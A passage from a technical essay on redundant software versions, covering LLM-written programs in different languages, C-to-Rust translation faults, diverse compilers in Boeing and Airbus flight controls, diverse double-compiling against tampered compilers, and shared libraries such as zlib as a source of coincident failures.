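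Luo and colleagues report one figure closer to a count of coincident failures, the share of questions that at least one of the five programs answered correctly. With ChatGPT, all five programs were wrong on 21.0% of questions in the best single language and on 16.1% in the mixture. The difference was smaller for the other models and almost zero for Code Llama (24.4% and 24.3%). Even ChatGPT's programs were far from failing independently. If they had failed independently on each question, at the rates measured for single attempts in each language, all five would have been wrong on only about 2% of questions.

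A proper comparison needs many programs per language from one model, all run on the same inputs. With θ_A and θ_B as the model's difficulty functions in languages A and B, the chance that a mixed pair fails together is

mean of θ_A θ_B = ½ (mean of θ_A² + mean of θ_B²) − ½ mean of (θ_A − θ_B)².

The first term is the average for the two kinds of same-language pair. The last term can't be negative, so mixed pairs never do worse than this average, even if the second language is merely less reliable on the same hard inputs. For example, suppose 10% of inputs are hard, and Python programs fail on these with probability 0.1 and Java programs with probability 0.2. Two Python versions fail together on 0.1% of all inputs, two Java versions on 0.4%, and a mixed pair on 0.2%. The mixed pair beats the average of 0.25%, but two Python versions do better still. Mixing languages is worthwhile only if mixed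 pairs fail together less often than pairs in the better language.

### What a faithful translation keeps

*C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) defines a correct translation as one in which the Rust program refines the C program, meaning that it can do only what the C program can do. If the C program has only one possible result for an input, the Rust program must produce that result, even if the specification requires a different one. If the C program's behaviour is undefined, the Rust program may do anything, including stop with an error.

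A made-up function for parcel prices shows the consequences. Its specification defines delivery zones 0 to 3, a surcharge of 10 for parcels of 30 kg or more, and a return value of −1 for an unknown zone.

```c
int price(int weight, int zone) {
    static const int rate[4] = {5, 8, 12, 20};
    int p = rate[zone];
    if (weight > 30)
        p += 10;
    return p;
}
```

The function should test for "weight >= 30", and it never checks the zone before using it as an array index. A close translation into Rust contains both faults.

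```rust
fn price(weight: i32, zone: i32) -> i32 {
    const RATE: [i32; 4] = [5, 8, 12, 20];
    let mut p = RATE[zone as usize];
    if weight > 30 {
        p += 10;
    }
    p
}
```

| Weight and zone | Required result | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg, zone 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 30 kg, zone 1 | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 kg, zone 4 | −1 | Undefined, often whatever number comes next in memory | Stops with an index error |

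The boundary error remains in the Rust version because the C program has a definite, wrong result for a parcel of exactly 30 kg. Both versions return 8, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The invalid array access makes the Rust version stop. It still doesn't return −1, but the system detects the failure.

Whether the Rust program stops depends on how the model translates the array access. Rust code that replaces a missing array entry with 0 would give zone 4 free delivery, and an unchecked access inside an "unsafe" block could read stray memory, as in C. Both would be correct translations by Kim and colleagues' definition, because the C program's behaviour for zone 4 is undefined.

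An unfaithful translation doesn't remove shared faults either, unless its changes happen to repair them. Suppose a C version fails on 100 inputs, and its translation fails on the same 100 and on 40 new ones. Both versions still fail together on 100 inputs, so the pair is no better than it would be with a faithful translation. The ratio R nevertheless rises from 1 to 1.2, because the average single version now fails on 120 inputs.

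### Whether models copy faults or repair them

The best evidence on ordinary wrong answers comes from *Unlocking LLM Repair Capabilities Through Cross-Language Translation and Multi-Agent Refinement*. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 to translate faulty contest programs among 11 languages and compared test results before and after. Of 4,318 wrong-answer cases, 3,881 (90%) remained unchanged, apparently with the same wrong output, which is the worst outcome for a vote. All 3,021 programs that ran out of time still did so after translation. Very few wrong answers became right.

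Faults tied more closely to the language often disappeared in translation. A C program with a missing semicolon worked in Python, which doesn't need semicolons, and another C program that exceeded its memory limit passed in Rust. The sample probably favours stubborn faults, since the system first tried to repair each program directly and translated those it couldn't fix. The survey *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) describes an older experiment in which GPT-4 sometimes translated incorrect Python programs into correct ones.

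Security faults follow a similar pattern. In *When Code Crosses Borders* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), five models translated 240 vulnerable files and 480 files in which the vulnerability had been fixed. The table shows how often a vulnerability survived translation and how often translation weakened the security of a fixed file.

| Translation | Old vulnerability survived | New vulnerability appeared |
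|---|---|---|
| PHP to Python | 75.7% | 41.5% |
| Java to Go | 65.7% | 38.5% |
| C or C++ to Rust | 54.5% | 18.2% |
| All five language pairs | 65.4% | 36.9% |

Missing or inadequate input checks survived most often, in 81% of cases. The figure for Rust seems high, because the C and C++ files all had memory faults, which safe Rust should largely prevent. But the reviewers read the code instead of running it, so they may have counted some accesses that would make a Rust program stop.

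*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) tested known vulnerabilities in C interpreters and found that none of the memory faults still corrupted memory after translation. The Rust programs ran normally, exited in an orderly way or failed with a different error, such as running out of memory. Two faults that exhausted the stack through endless recursion survived, because Rust's stack is also finite. An integer overflow also survived, but only in the release build. *SafeTrans* (2025) likewise found that arithmetic overflows often carry over from C to Rust when the translation adds no explicit checks.

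One of the interpreter translations changed the algorithm for managing memory rather than copying it. The C program had its own garbage collector, which finds and frees unused memory. The Rust version instead counts references to each object, which eliminated a whole class of collector faults but can leave some memory unreleased.

### Faults that translation adds

*Lost in Translation* (Pan, Ibrahimzada and colleagues, 2023) began the systematic study of translation errors. It collected more than 43,000 translations of 1,700 programs in five languages and classified 1,748 bugs by hand. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026) found that most of the general-purpose models it tested still had trouble with the target language's syntax. A compiler catches syntax errors, but not errors that appear only when the program runs.

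In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) looked for errors in the published output of eleven translation systems. He ran each C program and its Rust translation on the same generated inputs and counted a difference only if the C program's behaviour was defined. The output of all eleven systems included faulty translations. He found 160 defects in 126 translations, and 93 caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs.

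| Task | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the third hexagonal number | 15 | 9 |
| Pack the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46 into one number | 775,475,992 | 337 |
| Print the last three bytes of a file | Three bytes | Three lines |
| Append the first character of "hello" | "h" | "hello" |

The byte-packing error comes from the language's number types. C widens each byte before shifting it, but the Rust program shifted within eight bits, which had no effect, and then added the four bytes. Differences between libraries caused many other errors. In one system, about half the defects involved reading numbers, because Rust's standard function rejects text such as " 12", with a leading space, which the usual C functions accept. The hexagonal-number error is a new mistake in the algorithm, since the Rust program calculates n² instead of n(2n − 1).

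The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations, and for 81 of these the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposed the fault. The hexagonal program had passed a model checker, a tool that examines all possible inputs within set limits. The checker was set up to compare results only for n = 0 and n = 1, and because of another mistake it never reached the comparison. A working comparison would still have missed the fault, because both formulas give 0 for n = 0 and 1 for n = 1.

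Different models can also introduce the same fault during translation. *RustAssure* (2025) reports 25 distinct bugs in translations by several models. These bugs affected 37 functions, because some appeared with more than one model. Two translations of one C program may therefore share new faults as well as those already in the original.

Hassnain's count is incomplete because his tests caught only 20% to 91% of the bugs he planted, depending on the system. It also leaves out every fault that a translation copied from the C program, because that program served as the oracle. Twelve of the 160 defects arose because the Rust program followed a bug fix or a recorded expected output instead of the C code. An engineer may want such differences in a second version, even though they are defects in a translation.

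Newer models make far fewer translation errors, at least in small programs. Kim and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol translate 519 C programs averaging 13 lines. AI agents then proved 486 of the translations correct for all permitted inputs and without a limit on running time, and a proof checker verified the proofs. Only three translations were wrong. One failed on strings of more than four billion characters, and the other two stopped when the computer ran out of memory, whereas the C program would have stored a null pointer and continued. Hassnain had found defects in 48 of 305 older translations from the same collection.

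This is very useful for moving a C program to Rust, but a better translator is a worse source of versions with different faults. Each of the 486 proofs also guarantees that the Rust version repeats every wrong answer the C version gives on inputs where the C version's behaviour is defined.

### Choosing between the two routes

Solving the task afresh in each language protects against mistakes in the algorithm better than translating one solution, because the model has a chance to use another method or handle a case missed in another version. That chance may be small, since models seem to represent programs in a form shared across languages. Luo and colleagues' results suggest a modest gain from asking one model in several languages, and the study of 224 problems suggests a larger gain from also changing the model.

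Translation suits a program whose logic is already trusted. A Rust version of a well-tested C program can make memory faults halt the program visibly, and a version built with another toolchain can guard against compiler faults, as with the C-to-Go variants of the Galápagos project. Results are also easier to compare because both versions use the same method. A disagreement usually points to a translation error or to undefined behaviour in the original, so translations can help find these faults before release. An engineer should test the translation against the original on inputs that the model did not use to correct the translation.

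A developer can also combine the routes if every version has to run in one language, for example because a device has only a C compiler. The model can solve the task separately in Python, Java and C, and then translate the first two solutions into C. A faithful translation keeps any differences in method between the solutions, along with any mistakes.

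## Different compilers for the same program

A redundant system can also run one program in every channel and vary only the tools that turn it into machine code. This guards against compiler bugs and design faults in processors. Such faults are hard to find because the source code looks right and the compiler reports no error. The best-known examples are in aircraft flight controls, where Boeing and Airbus made different choices.

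### One Ada program on three processors

In the Boeing 777, three primary flight computers calculate how far to move the elevators, rudder and other control surfaces. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, explains that each computer contains three "lanes", making nine in all. The lanes run the same program, but Boeing's Y. C. Yeh wrote in 1996 that the three lanes in each computer have different processors, from Intel, Motorola and AMD, and different Ada compilers. Bartley calls the nine lanes "identical" because they do the same job, although their hardware differs. Pilgrim (2002), an engineer at the company that supplied the computers, mentions a subset of Ada running on three targets in *Boeing 777*.

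All three lanes of each computer calculate every command, and two lanes can outvote and exclude a third whose result differs. The three computers then compare their results, and each passes on the middle value. If they calculate 4.0, 4.1 and 9.7 degrees, the command is 4.1 degrees.

The arrangement depends on the compilers having different bugs. If one of the three compilers has a bug that corrupts a command, the same lane goes wrong in all three computers at once, but the other two lanes in each computer outvote it. If two of the compilers had the same bug, the faulty lanes would be the majority in every computer, and the second vote would compare three wrong commands.

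According to Pilgrim, Boeing originally planned to have versions of the program in C, Ada and PL/M, an older language for Intel processors. A text on the University of Bielefeld's website says that Boeing judged a single language better after long study, although the late change raised its short-term costs. *Computer Weekly* quoted experts who thought that Boeing had "defied the principles" of dissimilar redundancy. By a widely repeated account, the separate teams had to ask Boeing so many questions about the requirements that they were no longer independent, which is the kind of fault leak that worried Avizienis.

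Any coding mistake in the single Ada program is repeated in all nine lanes, and separate teams might still have caught some of these mistakes. Boeing relied on testing to find them, and Pilgrim thinks the 777 was probably tested more before its first flight than any earlier aircraft.

A second compiler would not have prevented the failure of the first Ariane 5 flight in 1996. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes how the active navigation unit shut down after a numeric overflow. The backup ran the same software and had just shut down for the same reason. The programmers had chosen a type too small for the number, and every correct compiler has to respect that choice.

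### Several languages in one Airbus

Airbus varies the programs as well as the tools. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) describes the A320's two types of flight control computer, which have different manufacturers and processors. Each computer has a control channel, which commands the surfaces, and a monitoring channel, which repeats the calculation. Airbus therefore needed four software packages instead of one.

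The two kinds of difference protect against different accidents. When a computer's two channels disagree, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. If both channels made the same mistake, they would agree on a wrong command, and a control surface could run to its limit. If both types of computer had the same fault, all five computers could shut down together.

Yeh (2016), in *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers*, lists the languages for the later A330 and A340.

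| Computer | How Airbus produced the code | Control channel | Monitoring channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Automatically | Assembly language | PL/M |
| Secondary | By hand | Assembly language | Pascal |

Language is only one of the differences. A lecture note, *The Airbus Flight Control System Architecture*, adds that different teams write the software for each channel. The two types of computer also have different functional specifications, and only one type contains the more sophisticated control laws. Because of these other differences, nobody can tell from the aircraft's safety record how much the use of different languages contributes.

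For the primary computers, engineers draw the control laws in a graphical language, and a tool turns the drawings into code. Briere and colleagues mention that this tool has two translators, one for each channel. A fault in one translator should therefore show up as a disagreement between the channels, as a compiler bug would on the 777. A mistake in a drawing that both channels use affects both.

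Comparing two channels can also shut down computers that are working correctly. On 14 June 2020, an A330 landing in Taipei lost all three primary computers almost at once, and with them the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Ashmore and colleagues note that the software had completed more than 8.7 million flights without this problem. Taiwan's investigators found that the two channels in each computer were running slightly out of sync. When the pilot used the pedals at touchdown, the channels' rudder commands differed by more than the permitted amount, although neither channel had the control law wrong, and one computer after another disconnected itself.

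### What the safety standards credit

Briere and colleagues describe dissimilar software as an extra precaution that doesn't reduce the effort required for software quality. DO-178C, the document authorities usually use to judge airborne software, includes different languages and compilers among the ways to make versions dissimilar. According to Ashmore and colleagues' summary of DO-178C, any work completed before the versions diverge can still cause shared errors, and the degree of dissimilarity is usually impossible to measure. Developers therefore normally use dissimilar versions in addition to the other activities that DO-178C requires.

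By this reasoning, when versions diverge matters more than how many differences they have. The 777's lanes diverge only at compilation, so a mistake in the requirements, design or source code affects all of them. The A320's two types of computer diverge earlier, at the functional specification.

Standards outside aviation are no more precise. The general safety standard IEC 61508 requires developers to look for common causes of failure and defend against the credible ones, but says no formula for combining techniques suits every application. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says some form of diversity may be necessary in addition to quality assurance. A 1994 report for the commission, NUREG/CR-6303, lists what makes two programs more diverse, with a different programming language last, after different algorithms, a different order of execution and a different operating system.

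Ashmore and colleagues found no standard way to assess how much protection any of these techniques gives, so a manufacturer can't claim a particular reduction in the PFD from using a second compiler.

### Whether two compilers have the same bugs

The best evidence comes from compiler testing. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently generated wrong code for others.

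Csmith generates programs without their expected output, so the researchers used differential testing. They compiled each program with several compilers, or with and without optimisation, and looked for differences in the output. Like the back-to-back testing of the PODS reactor programs, this method misses mistakes that all the versions share.

Yang and colleagues looked for the effect found in Knight and Leveson's experiment. They had not seen two unrelated C compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They suspected that most compiler bugs arise during transformations of the intermediate representation, the program's internal form between source code and machine code, and that this form differs greatly between compilers.

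This result is much better than any from the experiments with separately written programs, though the measure is also more lenient. A Csmith program prints a number with billions of possible values, so two compilers with different bugs would hardly ever print the same wrong number. They could still fail on the same program, which counts as a coincident failure, but differing wrong answers can't outvote a correct one.

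Compilers that share an optimiser can also share its bugs. Regehr (2026), who worked on Csmith, writes that the vast majority of bugs that random testing finds in production compilers are in their optimisers. The standard Rust compiler and Clang both use LLVM's optimiser, while GCC has its own. Compiling one C program with both GCC and Clang may therefore protect better against compiler bugs than writing the program in both C and Rust and building both versions with LLVM. The easiest alternative is to compile one channel with optimisation switched off, which avoids many of the faulty transformations without requiring a second compiler.

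CompCert, a C compiler whose core has a machine-checked proof of correctness, offers a different kind of protection. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the Csmith researchers, who spent about six CPU-years trying to break CompCert and were impressed by its "apparent unbreakability". Engineers who have a compiler like this have less reason to add a second one.

#### How often compiler bugs affect real programs

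Random testing finds compiler bugs using programs that look nothing like normal software, so the bugs may not matter in practice. In 2019 Michaël Marcozzi and three colleagues examined how a sample of known miscompilation bugs in Clang and LLVM affected 309 Debian Linux packages, with more than 10 million lines of code. Almost half of the bugs found by random testing changed the machine code of at least one package, but they caused only two failures in the packages' own tests. So for most programs, a second compiler protects against a rare kind of failure.

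Newer compilers can be much worse. One example is ptxas, Nvidia's tool for generating the final machine code for its graphics processors. In SemiAnalysis' *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, an engineer reports using the AI agents Codex and Claude to look for bugs in it. After three days the engineer had 40 programs that ptxas miscompiles, and a week later about 80, though some probably share a cause. Many reduced to fairly ordinary sequences of instructions.

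ptxas matters for redundancy because so much software depends on it. Programmers can write code for Nvidia's processors in C++, Python or several other languages, but nearly all of it normally passes through ptxas. Two versions in different languages would then share whatever bugs it has.

### Galápagos: many programs for one compiler

An engineer who has to keep a single compiler can vary the source code instead. Ron, Gaspar and colleagues (2024), in *Galápagos*, automated this with a language model. (Three of them later ran the launch interceptor experiment with coding agents.) They reasoned that a miscompilation often depends on small details of the source code, so a function written in another way may escape it. Galápagos works in four steps:

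1. The model, GPT-4o, receives a C function and writes ten versions that should do the same thing, in either C or Go.
2. Galápagos compiles each version, first alone and then inside the original project, and runs the project's tests.
3. A checking tool, alive-tv, tries to prove that the new version returns the same result as the original for every input. It compares the two in LLVM's intermediate representation, into which both C and Go can be compiled.
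4. Galápagos builds the original and the proved versions into one program. A small wrapper function calls all of them and returns a result only if they agree. Otherwise it stops the program.

Ron and colleagues tested this on 30 functions from six open-source projects, including OpenSSL and FFmpeg. The functions were 2 to 34 lines long, had no side effects and called no other functions. Each function had ten versions in each language, making 300 versions per language.

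| Stage | C versions | Go versions |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled alone | 298 | 278 |
| Compiled in the project | 288 | 229 |
| Passed the project's tests | 248 | 207 |
| Proved equivalent | 97 | 73 |
| Still distinct after full optimisation | 72 | 21 |

(The paper's introduction gives a total of 234 equivalent versions, but its detailed results add up to 170.)

Nearly two thirds of the versions that passed the tests didn't get a proof. Some of these may have been correct, because alive-tv can't handle every LLVM instruction. Others were wrong in ways that the tests had missed. For x = 131,074 and y = 51,111,936, one function in the cryptography library libsodium should return x + y + 2xy = 13,398,943,041,538, but one rewritten version returned 7,235,012,610. Keeping only the lowest 32 bits of the product xy gives exactly this result, so the model had apparently used too small a type for the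 multiplication.

Differences in source code can overstate diversity, as the last row of the table shows. Optimisation turned many different-looking versions into the same machine code. This affected the Go versions most, usually leaving only one distinct version per function. The remaining Go versions differed more from the original in the processor instructions they used than the C versions did, with an average overlap of 69% compared with 81%.

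#### Three known compiler bugs

To test the protection, Ron and colleagues chose three unresolved miscompilation bugs in Clang. For each bug, they had Galápagos rewrite a minimal function that triggered it.

| Clang version and options | Proved versions | Versions in the program, with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 15.0.0, -O1 | 10 | 11 |
| 17.0.0, -Os | 10 | 11 |
| 18.0.0, -march=znver4 -flto -O3 | 2 | 3 |

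None of the rewritten versions triggered the bugs. The original returned a wrong value each time, the wrapper detected the disagreement, and the program stopped instead of using that value. A majority vote would have given the right answer in these cases, because only the original was wrong. Ron and colleagues suggest other voting rules as future work.

Three successes out of three are encouraging, but the test was easy because a minimal example contains little besides the exact pattern that triggers the bug, so almost any rewriting may break that pattern. All the versions were also in C, so the test doesn't show whether the Go versions would have done as well.

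Writing in Go adds less toolchain diversity here than it seems to. A compiler's front end translates source code into an intermediate representation, its optimiser improves that representation, and its back end generates machine code. The Go versions have their own front end but share the LLVM optimiser and back end with all the other versions. A back-end bug that corrupted a common instruction could therefore affect every version.

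The system fails to protect against bugs in Clang's front end for another reason. The checker compares each new version with the front end's translation of the original function. If that translation is wrong, only a version with the same wrong behaviour can pass.

The extra versions also take time to run. A function with two versions took about twice as long as the original (range 1.04 to 3.75 times), and each further version added more time. One FFmpeg function with 11 versions took 9.5 times as long. Only the protected functions slow down, so a project could accept the delay for a few critical ones.

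#### How much a second compiler is worth

The proved versions in Galápagos repeat the original program's wrong results, and the wrapper accepts them. Kim and colleagues' proved translations from C to Rust also repeat the original's wrong results, as do versions made by compiling one unchanged program with several compilers.

A short calculation gives the value of the second compiler. Let s be the share of inputs on which the source code is wrong, and c the share on which the source is right but a compiler bug makes the program fail. Each version has a PFD of s + c. If the two compilers' bugs affect different inputs, a 1-out-of-2 pair fails only where the source is wrong, so

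R = (s + c) / s = 1 + c/s.

| Source wrong (s) | Compiler wrong (c) | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.001 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,001 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a second compiler makes sense in an airliner and hardly anywhere else. It is worthwhile only after other methods have removed nearly all the mistakes from the source code. Typical AI-written programs still have far too many mistakes for that. In the study of 224 contest problems, about a third of the programs that had passed basic tests still had a fault.

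### Using a second compiler to detect a tampered one

An attacker can also tamper with a compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that adds a secret password to the login program whenever it compiles that program. It also detects when it is compiling its own source code and inserts both changes into the new copy of itself. The attacker can then delete the changes from the source. Anyone who reads the source finds nothing, and recompiling it with the existing compiler produces another tampered compiler.

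David A. Wheeler developed a defence called diverse double-compiling, the subject of his 2009 doctoral thesis. In the simplest case, an investigator has a compiler A as machine code, A's published source code S, and an unrelated compiler T.

1. Compile S with A. The output should be identical to A, which confirms that the investigator has the right source and settings.
2. Compile S with T. The result is a new compiler, B. Its machine code differs from A's because T generated it, but it should behave as S prescribes.
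3. Compile S with B. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, byte by byte.

If A is a faithful build of S, then A and B are two builds of the same program. They may run at different speeds, but they must produce the same output when given S as input, so C must be identical to A. If A contains a trick that isn't in S, B doesn't have it, and C differs from A. The method has to compile twice because comparing B with A directly would be pointless, since two compilers normally generate different machine code even from clean source code.

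Wheeler proved formally that a match means that A corresponds to its source, given certain assumptions. He also tried the method on a small C compiler, on a small Lisp compiler in a clean and a deliberately corrupted form, and on GCC, with Intel's compiler as the second one. The main assumptions are these:

- T translates S correctly and has no hidden trick that affects S or the compilers built from it. T may have other bugs, and even other tricks.
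- Compilation is repeatable. If a compiler writes the time of day or leftover memory contents into its output, two honest builds will differ.
- S doesn't depend on behaviour that the language leaves undefined, since T and A could then treat it differently.
- The operating system and the tool that compares the files are honest.

A mismatch therefore calls for an investigation but doesn't prove tampering. A match doesn't prove that the compiler is good either, because any bug or openly written backdoor in S will also be in both A and C.

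To defeat the test, an attacker must also tamper with T and know in advance which compiler the investigator will choose. Repeating the test with several unrelated compilers makes this harder.

### What an AI-written compiler adds

For diverse double-compiling, T can be slow and generate slow code, as long as it translates S correctly. An AI-written compiler might fill this role, or serve as the second compiler in a redundant system. In early 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a first test of the idea. Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three processor families and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

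It is debatable how independent Claude's C compiler is of existing compilers. The agents had no internet access, but Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, recognised the design and much of the vocabulary of LLVM, which he created. He thinks Claude had effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. Derek Jones suspected that Claude had copied code from existing compilers, but when he searched elsewhere for a selection of the compiler's comments, he found no matches (Shape of Code, *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, 2026).

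The agents also used GCC to find their mistakes. When Linux failed to run, they compiled a random selection of its files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If that version of Linux worked, the fault was in a file outside the selection. If it failed, they switched more files to GCC until they found the fault.

#### Its bugs are not GCC's bugs

The new compiler made different mistakes, whatever its origins. In early random tests, it miscompiled 14 of 101 programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by YARPGen, another tool from Regehr's group. Regehr then ran YARPGen repeatedly, reduced each failing program to a few lines and had Codex fix the bug. After 11 fixes, the compiler miscompiled none of about 200,000 YARPGen programs and then none of about 200,000 Csmith programs.

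Ten of the 11 bugs concerned the size or sign of integers, according to Codex's descriptions. One of Regehr's examples divides the unsigned number 3,357,492,005 by 3, which should give 1,119,164,001. If the compiler treats the number as a signed 32-bit integer, it becomes −937,475,291 and the result is −312,491,763. Regehr considers these the errors of someone who hasn't read the C standard closely. He doesn't think his group ever found a similar bug in GCC, and he recalls only one or two in an early version of Clang.

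GCC and Claude's compiler should rarely fail on the same program, because GCC's remaining bugs are mostly in its sophisticated optimiser and Claude's compiler barely optimises at all. YARPGen works out in advance what each program should print, so unlike Csmith it could have exposed a bug that the new compiler shared with GCC and LLVM. It found no failures in 200,000 programs, so such shared bugs are unlikely, at least for the kinds of code that YARPGen generates. The failure rate on that code is probably below 1.5 in 100,000. Two compilers written by the same model would be less reassuring because they could easily share mistakes about signed numbers, just as the agents' launch interceptor programs made the same mistake about a circle.

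Jones tested rare C features with examples from his book on the C standard. The compiler handled complex numbers, unusual characters in names and obscure rules of scope. But it accepted many programs that a C compiler must reject, such as those with arithmetic on whole data structures or two conflicting declarations of one name. Jones attributes this to the training data, since nearly all published C code has already passed a compiler. He also found that the compiler's code for one standard optimisation had no effect on its output.

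A second compiler can expose faults in the source before the program runs, by rejecting or warning about code that the first one let through. This is one of the few ways it helps against programmers' mistakes. Claude's compiler offers little of this benefit because of its missing checks, so a project would have to get its warnings elsewhere.

#### Limits as an independent check

The compiler has more practical weaknesses for diverse double-compiling. It accepts only C, so it could check only a compiler written in C, and current versions of GCC and Clang are mostly C++. The standard Rust compiler, which relies on LLVM, compiled Claude's code, so tampering hidden in LLVM could have spread to the new compiler. Carlini also mentions that the new compiler's own assembler and linker, which produce the final machine code, were still buggy, and that the demonstration used GCC's instead. An investigator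 would have to make sure that none of these borrowed parts could carry the same tampering as the compiler under test.

A cheap second compiler would be most useful where only one exists, as is nearly the case with ptxas. But Claude's agents needed a reliable compiler to compare theirs with. If the only reference is the compiler being checked, agents that treat every disagreement as their own mistake will copy its bugs. They would need another source of correct answers, such as test programs with known output.

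## Shared libraries and differing arithmetic

Libraries are part of a toolchain, and many serve several languages. Python, Java and Rust programs can all call the same compiled C code to compress a file, check a signature or solve a set of equations. A fault in that code affects all of them, as a fault in python-chess would have affected the CSS chess engine that borrowed its rules. Giving each version its own libraries removes this risk, but separate libraries often calculate slightly different numbers, which can make correct versions disagree.

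### One compression fault in several languages

The C library zlib compresses data by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier copies. In 2018 Danilo Ramos of Eideticom reported a fault in it, now listed as CVE-2018-25032. While compressing, zlib keeps a table of how far back each copy lies, and it writes its output into memory that overlaps this table. The output normally stays clear of the entries zlib has yet to read. On rare inputs with many distant copies, it overwrote some of them, and zlib produced a corrupt file or crashed. The fault was about 13 years old when Ramos reported it, and no release corrected it until 2022.

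A program's exposure to this fault depended on how it reached its compression code.

| Language | Common route | Code that does the compressing |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Standard module "zlib" | zlib |
| Java | Standard package "java.util.zip" | zlib |
| Rust | Package "flate2" | Rust code by default, zlib if the programmer selects it |
| Go | Standard package "compress/flate" | Go code |

A Python and a Java version therefore share a compressor, while a Rust and a Go version normally use different ones. One line in the Rust version's build file can change which compressor it uses. Compression settings also mattered. Python lets programmers change more of them than Java does, so two versions that both used zlib did not necessarily fail on the same inputs.

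A shared library limits R just as shared source code does. If each version has a PFD of 1 in 1,000, and a library they all use causes failures on 1 input in 100,000, R can't exceed 100.

Versions can also share data. Python, Java and Rust programs usually get their time-zone rules from the same public database, so a wrong entry affects all of them. An outdated copy affects only the version that uses it. For example, most of Mexico abolished summer time in October 2022, so a program with older rules would have been an hour off the following summer.

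### What models import when left free

Models tend to choose the same libraries. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 Python tasks and asked them to use an external library without naming one. All eight used the same three libraries most often: NumPy for calculation, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. For 305 of the tasks, the reference solution didn't need NumPy, but it still turned up in answers to 192 of them. (Rewording the request for an external library made little difference.)

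The researchers also asked each model 100 times to write the first code for five kinds of project. The table shows the most common library for each kind and its average share across the eight models.

| Project | Most common library | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Web scraper | BeautifulSoup | 100% |
| Database | SQLAlchemy | Almost 100% |
| Web server | Flask | 88% |
| Deep learning | TensorFlow | 70% |
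| Distributed computing | Dask | 52% |

For a web scraper, then, a different model would still have used the same library, but a different language would have required another one because these are Python packages. The new library could still use the same compiled code. Twist and colleagues didn't measure that overlap because they examined only Python libraries.

When the models could choose the language, they usually chose Python too, using it for 90% to 97% of benchmark tasks. In five projects where speed or control over the machine mattered, Python was still the most common choice in 23 of 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust. A model's first recommendation matched the language it used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. Someone who wants versions in different languages therefore has to specify the languages, and checking which language a model used is more reliable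 than asking which it would use.

Coding agents appear to use more varied libraries when they work in existing projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that agents had proposed to 1,832 projects. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries. But only 1.3% of the proposals added a new dependency, so much of this variety probably came from libraries the projects already used. Redundant versions are written from scratch, so the five new projects are a closer comparison, even though the eight models date from around 2024.

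### What a dependency list would reveal

An engineer can look for shared libraries by listing each version's dependencies down to the compiled code, for example when three versions of a program all unpack compressed files and check the files' signatures.

| Version | Signatures | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| Python | OpenSSL, through the package "cryptography" | zlib |
| Rust | OpenSSL, through the package "openssl" | A Rust library |
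| Java | Java's own code | zlib |

No library appears in all three versions, but OpenSSL and zlib each appear in two, so a fault in either could defeat a majority vote. Giving the Rust version a signature library written in Rust would remove one of these overlaps.

The import statements alone would not have shown the problem, because "cryptography" and "openssl" look like different libraries. Lock files are more useful because they also record indirect dependencies, the packages that other packages bring in. Twist and Zhang ignored lock files because they wanted to know what agents chose for themselves, but indirect dependencies can cause coincident failures just as easily as direct ones. Even a lock file can miss compiled code. The Python package "cryptography" usually includes its own copy of OpenSSL, so the engineer also has to check which native libraries each program contains or loads.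 Using different releases of one library helps little, because they can share a fault, as every zlib release did for more than a decade.

*Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) models applications, libraries and operating systems as separate layers, each with its own number of independent implementations. By that count, the example has three applications but only two compressors and two signature checkers.

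A prompt can specify libraries as easily as a language, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares the failures of versions made this way. *Economics of Resilient Cloud Services* (2016) suggested varying libraries, compilers and runtimes to slow down attackers, as a weak, cheap form of N-version programming, but it reported no experiment on coincident failures. Such an experiment would also have to measure how much changing libraries reduces each version's reliability. A widely used cryptography library has been through years of testing, and an obscure replacement, or one that a model writes, may add more faults than the shared ones it removes.

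### Correct versions on either side of a threshold

Versions that share no underlying components can be hard to compare. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that correct versions can produce completely different outputs when they compare numbers of limited precision.

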